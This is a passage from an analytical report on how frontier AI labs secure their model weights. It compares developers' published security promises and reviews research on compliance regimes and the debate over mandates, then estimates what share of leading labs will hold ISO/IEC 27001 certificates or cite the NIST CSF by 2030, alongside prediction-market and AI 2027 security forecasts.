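By December 2025, METR had found twelve such policies, and all except the one from the South Korean company Naver included security for model weights. These are some of the promises:

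| Developer | What its policy promised | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | security level 2 for some dangerous abilities and level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research | RAND's levels |
| Magic | measures to make theft extremely difficult for criminals and, eventually, for states | recommendations in RAND's report |
| G42 | four levels, the highest strong enough to resist thieves with state support | its own levels |
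| Anthropic | protection against most attackers, including criminals and corporate spies | "industry-standard security frameworks", unnamed |
| Microsoft | for high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | attackers it should stop |
| xAI | protection against "a motivated non-state actor" | attackers it should stop |
| Meta | for the most dangerous models, protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | its own judgement |

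Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the CSF appears in the passages on securing model weights that METR quotes from developers' policies. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR quotes, and other developers may have revised theirs too.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources behind the security sections of policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The list includes SP 800-53, SOC 2, RAND's report on securing model weights and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It includes neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the CSF, although all three companies report ISO/IEC 27001 certification for products or cloud services. When these labs write about catastrophic risk, they seem to find specific controls and levels of attacker capability more useful than a general management standard.

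Google DeepMind's policy is unusual because an outsider could check it against a published scale. But it only "recommends" security level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research at Google, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level. This condition is reasonable for a company that fears losing ground to less careful rivals, but it also means that no lab has to go first.

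SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to comply with their published frameworks, which makes some of these promises less voluntary. But each lab still writes its own promises and can leave itself a lot of discretion, as Meta's wording shows.

### What makes security rules work

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied how governments and industries have persuaded companies to improve security. They say they examined seven American compliance regimes but list eight, which are FedRAMP and those covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, health records and payment cards. They also conducted 17 interviews, mostly about what help labs needed, but spoke to relatively few current lab employees.

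They identified four things that a regime needs: a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for companies that don't comply. The failures are more informative than the list:

- **Authority:** The electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme for years, and some companies didn't fully follow it. After a huge blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005.
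- **Staff:** The US health department's team for investigating breaches of medical privacy shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose. At one point it had 60 investigators for a sector with more than a million organisations.
- **Verification:** The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security. In 2019 auditors checked a sample and found missing basics such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.
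- **Technical skill:** Some of the scanning tools used for the payment card standard missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- **Upkeep:** The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant.

The third failure is directly relevant to the CSF, because a lab that says it follows the framework is also attesting to its own compliance. Many defence contractors fell short even though they had a precise list of controls and could lose a valuable customer. There is little reason to expect labs to do better with the CSF, which is less precise, when no one checks whether they follow it.

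ISO/IEC 27001 has independent checks, but its auditors have little power to approve a company's security plan and risk assessment. Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive rules, which tell a company what to do, from flexible ones, which let it choose how to reach a goal or respond to its risks. Flexible rules suit varied organisations but also allow companies to invest too little, so the researchers think it critical that an overseer approve the plan and assessment.

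Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one system for AI. They describe four approaches and rate each one:

| Approach | Security achieved | Chance that labs comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards that the law enforces | high | high | high |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | medium | medium | medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | medium to low | medium to low | low |
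| Self-regulation, with government help | low | low | low |

The first option would apply to every developer of high-risk models. Inspectors would visit, government teams would try to break in, and penalties would rise with the seriousness of the violation. The second would extend FedRAMP to developers themselves, so a lab would have to secure its development practices to win federal customers. Under the third, labs would agree on shared controls and pay outside assessors to check them. This resembles ISO/IEC 27001 certification, except that labs would have much less freedom to choose requirements. The fourth would give willing labs access to government intelligence, penetration testers and staff vetting.

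The choice of regime depends mostly on how dangerous one expects stolen models to be. Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the risks are more modest. Their ratings of the regimes are judgements, because they had too little public data on breaches to establish which regime produces the best security. The evidence on how to get companies to comply is therefore much better than the evidence on whether compliance prevents theft.

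### The argument over mandates

Mitch and colleagues doubt that labs will protect their most valuable asset well enough without a mandate. They accept the reasonable objections that labs already have a strong reason to protect it and that many have the money and skill to do so without government help. But security takes time in a race, and a lab may put less effort into it if its rivals are doing the same. Former employees of frontier labs have described a lax approach to security for this reason. Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on outsiders.

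The cost of compliance is a serious objection for small firms. American companies with fewer than 50 employees report that security rules for defence work are a barrier to getting contracts, and some give up defence work. Large companies can spread the cost of a compliance team over more sales, so a strict rule might protect them from competition.

The usual reply is to regulate only the largest developers. SB 53 reserves its framework requirement for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European code allows simpler compliance for smaller firms. The code's safety and security chapter was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. But thresholds can go out of date. The drafters warned that the AI Act's computing-power threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

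A mandate could also encourage the box-ticking that critics already see in ISO/IEC 27001. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that rigid rules encourage it, but a security manager they interviewed found detailed rules for classified information easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Both could be right. A rule that a lab must encrypt its weights is easy to check and worth having, but it won't help the lab find a copy it has forgotten. Testing a lab's defences by trying to break in is a better remedy for box-ticking than more paperwork, because it can expose weaknesses even when the paperwork is complete.

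The hardest objection to answer is that security rules would slow research. Larkfield's researchers would lose time to approvals and restricted networks even if every rule were sensible. A mandate reduces the competitive disadvantage by slowing a lab's domestic rivals too, but foreign labs may not face the same rules. However, if a lab moves quickly and has its weights stolen, those foreign rivals get the results of its work. The amount of delay worth accepting therefore depends on how likely theft is, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

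These arguments apply much more to a demanding mandate than to a requirement for ISO/IEC 27001 alone. Six of the seven developers examined earlier already report certification or compliance, so a law that required only a certificate would cost them little and change almost nothing. To have more effect, the law would have to require that the certified scope include research systems and model weights, and let someone outside the lab set a limit on acceptable risk. Most of the objections about cost and delay would then apply again.

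## What share of leading labs will comply by 2030?

At the end of 2030, about 84% of leading labs will probably have an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for at least some of their products, but only about 18% will have a public certificate that covers research systems and weights. Both figures are this report's estimates, based on rough guesses about individual labs, which are listed below so that readers can substitute their own.

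The question comes from *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023), a list of several hundred questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the list to better understand AI progress. More than 70 of the questions are based on ideas from the 2023 expert survey. Question 21 is about the proportion of leading labs that will be "in compliance with one or other" of ISO/IEC 27001 and the CSF in 2025, 2030 and 2035.

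Nobody seems to have published a forecast for this question. Mathers and colleagues, who posed it as question 21, didn't answer it and gave it one star out of three for importance. They gave two stars to a question about whether national security experts will think leading labs are secure enough to make theft by the Chinese government unfeasible. They also suggested which three-star questions to send to forecasting tournaments or research groups, but didn't suggest this for question 21.

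### What would count as complying

The wording "one or other" lets a lab count by meeting whichever standard is easier. For most labs that is the CSF, because it doesn't require an auditor's approval. The question doesn't specify scope, so a certificate for a single chatbot would count as much as one for a whole company. The survey statement behind the question also called for standards "tailored to an AGI context", but Mathers and colleagues dropped that condition.

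They proposed that a "resolution council" make a subjective judgement where no public source gives the answer. They did not assign question 21 to the council, but a council would suit it well, because labs might show a trusted panel the certificates and Profiles that they keep from the public. The council would still have to decide what compliance means, so the estimates below use the same three readings as the earlier count of certificates: a certificate for some products, a certificate that covers research systems and weights, and a public statement that the security programme follows the CSF.

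### Who is a leading lab?

Mathers and colleagues define a leading lab as one that has, within the last two years, made a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest run up to that time. The size of a run is the number of calculations it takes, which is convenient to count in septillions (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

The definition is more generous than it sounds. A lab needs only one large run in two years, and it has to come within a factor of 100 of the record on the date of that run, not today's record. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, and from Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, give these minimums:

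| When the lab trained its model | Largest known run at the time | Minimum to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 50 septillion | 0.5 septillion |
| Early 2025 | Grok 3, 460 septillion | 4.6 septillion |
| Late 2025 | Grok 4, about 500 septillion | 5 septillion |
| Since September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, about 940 septillion | 9.4 septillion |

Of two Chinese labs, Alibaba narrowly exceeds the minimum of 4.6 septillion training calculations and Moonshot falls short. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, which is a short piece of text. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, from May 2025, uses 22 billion of its weights at a time and learned from 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 septillion calculations (6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion). Moonshot's Kimi K2, released two months later, uses 32 billion weights at a time and learned from 15.5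 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.0 septillion calculations.

Both results are uncertain because the record consists of estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even a "confident" figure could be three times too high or too low, and a "speculative" one could be wrong by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

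With those caveats, 16 labs plausibly qualify in December 2026:

| Labs | Evidence | Do they qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | They made the seven largest known runs. | yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (2025) probably took 50 to 200 septillion. | yes |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra (2025) took about 11 septillion. | yes |
| Alibaba | Its largest Qwen3 model took about 4.8 septillion. | barely |
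| ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu | Each made a run of 18 to 36 septillion in 2024, just over two years ago. | probably, through newer models |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 took about 3.0 septillion. | probably, through newer models |
| Amazon, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Tencent | There is no clear estimate for the last two years. | possibly |

This list adds Huawei and Nvidia to the earlier list of 15 developers. It omits Cohere because Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest models includes none from Cohere.

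A stricter definition of "leading lab" would change the answer considerably. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of developers' computing power cover the five companies it believes had the most in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Three of those five (60%) have public evidence of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, compared with five of the 16 labs on the longer list (31%). The gap arises mainly because the longer list includes ten labs whose certification status remains unchecked.

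### The answer for 2025

Google and Microsoft both held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere also list the standard, but on pages that are undated or from 2026, which don't establish when each company was first certified. At least two of the seven developers examined earlier (29%) were therefore certified in 2025, and the true number was probably closer to six (86%).

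Those seven were only a fraction of the leading labs at the time. The two-year window for a count at the end of 2025 begins at the start of 2024, when half a septillion was enough to qualify. Epoch AI's figures put at least 15 developers above that line, including Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and two start-ups, Inflection and 01.AI. Google is the only one with dated evidence of a certificate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral probably had one, SpaceXAI probably didn't, and the status of the other ten is unknown. It is reasonable to guess that a majority had a certificate, but the evidence is consistent with almost any share.

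Under the second reading, the public count for 2025 is zero, since no developer had published a scope that named research systems or weights.

The question is hardest to answer for 2025 under the third reading. The security pages of five developers did not mention the CSF in 2026, which is weak evidence about the year before. This reading would still be the easiest to research, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia all had to describe their cybersecurity in annual reports for 2025, and someone could read the relevant pages in an afternoon.

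### How to estimate the share for 2030

The expected share of labs that will comply is the average of their individual probabilities of complying. Suppose eight of 12 labs have certificates and are each 95% likely to keep them, while the other four are each 50% likely to get one. The expected number with certificates is 8 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.5 = 9.6, or 80% of the 12.

The actual estimate covers the 16 labs in three groups. It uses the first reading, so a lab complies if it holds a certificate for any product on 31 December 2030.

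| Group | Labs | Chance for each lab | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of a certificate | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral | 95% | 4.75 |
| Unchecked, with a cloud business | Alibaba, Amazon, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent | 90% | 4.5 |
| The rest | DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, Nvidia, SpaceXAI, Zhipu | 70% | 4.2 |
| All 16 | | | 13.45, or 84% |

The first group gets 95% because business customers will keep asking for certificates, and renewing one is much easier than getting the first. Cloud customers also expect certificates, so the second group probably has them already. The 70% for the third group is the least certain estimate in the table. Four years is plenty of time to get certified, but a lab that gives away its weights or sells mainly to consumers has less reason to do so. The overall share would be 77% if the right figure for this group were 50%, and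 92% if it were 90%.

Under the second reading, the outcome depends mostly on whether somebody powerful starts asking for certificates that cover research. Customers don't ask for them, so labs have little reason to act alone, and adding up separate estimates for each lab would be misleading. This estimate assumes a 20% chance that a law, a regulator or a large government buyer demands independent certification of the systems that hold weights, and accepts ISO/IEC 27001 for the purpose. If that happens, perhaps half of the 16 labs would have such a certificate by the end of 2030, since a US or EU demand would not reach every Chinese lab. Without that demand, perhaps 10% would get one voluntarily. The expected share is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%.

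The third reading depends heavily on which labs belong to listed American companies, because many such companies name the CSF in their annual reports. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia already file these reports, and Anthropic has applied to go public. Assigning each of these six a 70% chance of citing the CSF gives an expected 4.2 labs. OpenAI and SpaceXAI get 50% each, which adds one more. Mistral and the seven Chinese labs have little reason to cite an American framework, so they get 15% each, which adds 1.2. The sum is 6.4 of 16 labs, or 40%.

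Under Mathers and colleagues' wording of the question, either standard is enough. If having a certificate is independent of mentioning the CSF for each lab, the probabilities above imply that about 90% of labs will comply. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI account for more than half of the increase from 84%, because each could lack a certificate and still comply by citing the CSF.

| Reading | This report's estimate for the end of 2030 | Plausible range |
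|---|---|---|
| A certificate for at least some products | 84% | 65% to 95% |
| A certificate whose scope includes research systems and weights | 18% | 0% to 60% |
| A public statement that the security programme follows the CSF | 40% | 20% to 65% |
| The question as worded (a certificate or a CSF statement) | 90% | 75% to 100% |

The ranges are judgements too. They are wider than the arithmetic alone would suggest, because labs tend to move together.

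### Why labs' outcomes are linked

If each lab decided independently, surprises in one direction would usually offset some in the other. Under the first reading, there would then be roughly a two-in-three chance that the share falls within about nine percentage points of 84%.

But the labs sell to many of the same customers, rent from the same cloud companies and, within each country, face the same laws, and they watch each other. If OpenAI advertised a certificate that covered its model weights, buyers could ask Anthropic and Google why theirs did not, and all three might have one within two years. A publicly confirmed theft of weights could have a similar effect on the whole industry in a few months.

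Several labs could also drop ISO/IEC 27001 around the same time. If customers and governments started asking for NIST's planned controls for AI developers, or for the SL5 Task Force's standard, these labs might decide the older certificate was no longer worth maintaining. The share that complies would then fall even though security had improved.

Linked outcomes make extreme results more likely without changing the expected share. This matters most for the second reading, where 18% is an average of one future in which about a tenth of labs have a certificate that covers research and another in which about half do.

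### Mandates, new labs, mergers and secrecy

A law requiring an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would push the first figure close to 100% among the labs it covered, but it would raise the second only slightly unless it also specified the certificate's scope.

New labs would probably lower the share for a while, since a young company tends to train a model before it hires a compliance team. If four new labs joined the list, each with a 50% chance of having a certificate, the first figure would fall from 84% to 77%. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have used more than 100 septillion calculations in training by the start of 2027, and more than 200 models by 2030, which suggests that many companies will be able to afford training runs of that size.

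But the minimum for a leading lab rises with the record. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the record grew that fast for four years after GPT-6 Astra, it would increase about 340-fold. A lab would then need a run of roughly 3,200 septillion to qualify, more than three times GPT-6 Astra's. Few start-ups could pay for that, and the list might shrink to rich companies, nearly all of which have certificates. However, the known record has grown much more slowly recently, only about doubling between Grok 3 in early 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

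Mergers would have little effect on the expected share. If a certified company bought one of the six labs in the third group, the share would rise by about one percentage point. Even if all seven Chinese labs merged into one national project, the share would stay at around 82%, assuming the project had a 50% chance of being certified. Such a project might not sell to foreign businesses, and so might not need an international certificate. A merger could have a larger effect on what the certificate means, because a research unit might end up in Google DeepMind's position.

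Secrecy makes it hard to count both the leading labs and those that comply. Developers increasingly keep the size of their training runs secret, so it may be impossible to say which labs are leading in 2030. Some also show certificates only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. If one in ten certified labs kept its certification private, someone relying on public evidence would report 76% instead of 84%. This problem affects the second reading more, because a lab may not want attackers to know which research systems its auditors have examined.

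### Forecasts about the law

Mathers and colleagues paired their question with question 22, which they rated more important. Question 22 is about the chance that the US, the EU, China, South Korea, Japan or Canada will legally require compliance with "some particular information security standard" by 2026, 2031 and 2036. China arguably already does, through its Multi-Level Protection Scheme. The main American and European laws on frontier AI do not require any particular standard.

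Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, hosts a looser version of this question, *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, with a deadline of 2030. The combined forecast was 83% in December 2024, with a range of 60% to 90%, and 87% in November 2025, the latest figure available. The number of forecasters rose only from 46 to 55 over those 11 months, so many of the predictions may be old.

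dschwarz, a Metaculus user, wrote a twin question with a deadline of 1 January 2026. The forecast for that one was 56% in December 2024, but by October 2025 Metaculus showed it at 10%. Forecasters had evidently expected Congress to move faster than it did. They did not become more pessimistic about 2030, which makes sense if they thought that the legislation was late and not dead. It is also what one would see if few people had gone back to update the longer forecast.

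Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, are similarly confident. In February 2026, they put the chance of a mandate by 2028 at 88% in *Will the US implement information security requirements for frontier AI models*, and Manifold's version of the 2030 question stood at 80%. The 88% deserves little weight because only four people had traded in that market.

These numbers look high beside a forecast from August 2025, when Metaculus (2025) gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The deadlines differ by almost a year, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Security is less controversial than safety testing, since almost nobody in Congress wants China to steal American models. A requirement for "cybersecurity around AI models" could also be narrow, such as a clause in a defence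 bill that applies only to military contractors.

For the same reason, the 87% does not contradict the 20% used above for a demand that labs certify the systems holding their weights. If Congress copied California's SB 53, which requires no certificate, the Metaculus question would probably resolve to yes even if no lab changed the scope of its certificate.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

Other forecasters have tried to predict how secure labs will be, regardless of certification. The most detailed attempt is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which supplements AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. It adapts RAND's five security levels. A lab reaches a given level for protecting model weights if it has a 95% chance of withstanding the corresponding class of attacker for two months. A separate scale covers research secrets, which are much harder to protect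 because a thief needs only about a kilobyte of text, while a model's weights might take up 2 terabytes.

Dean made these predictions in April 2025:

- Leading American labs would stay at level 2 for weights until 2026, mainly because around 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights. Google might already be at level 3.
- They would reach level 3 during 2026, chiefly by restricting fast connections out of their data centres.
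- They would not greatly improve the security of their offices or staff in 2026, so research secrets would remain easy to steal.
- China would steal the weights of the most advanced American model in early 2027. The leading American lab would respond by moving to level 4.

The first prediction agrees with the SL5 Task Force's co-lead, who estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing level 2. The prediction and the estimate are not fully independent, because Dean drew partly on anonymous workshop polls of security professionals, and the same people may have influenced both.

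The record on level 3 is mixed. Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic in May 2025, earlier than Dean thought labs would have much reason to. But RAND's level 3 also requires protection against insiders, and Anthropic said at the time that it did not claim to be protected against employees who could access the weights. No lab has published evidence that it meets the whole level, so it may never be clear whether this prediction was right.

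The prediction about offices and staff has held up better. Two incidents in October 2026, the intrusion into Anthropic's business systems and the recording device allegedly hidden at OpenAI, both involved the kind of information that Dean expected labs to protect poorly. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Dean also expected about 1% of the roughly 2,000 people with access to a leading lab's secrets, or about 20 people, to be leaking them to China in 2026. Outsiders cannot check that figure.

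The predicted theft is not due until early 2027. The nearest comparison is a Manifold market on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that hackers have stolen a model's weights. It stood at 41% in May 2026, although one trader pointed out that nobody had documented such a theft in the two and a half years since the market opened. Another trader put the chance at 18%. The market can resolve to yes only if a lab discovers and discloses the theft, so a successful theft by a foreign intelligence service might never count.

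The security professionals in Dean's polls were more pessimistic about a longer period. They largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Such a theft could happen even if every leading lab has a certificate by then.
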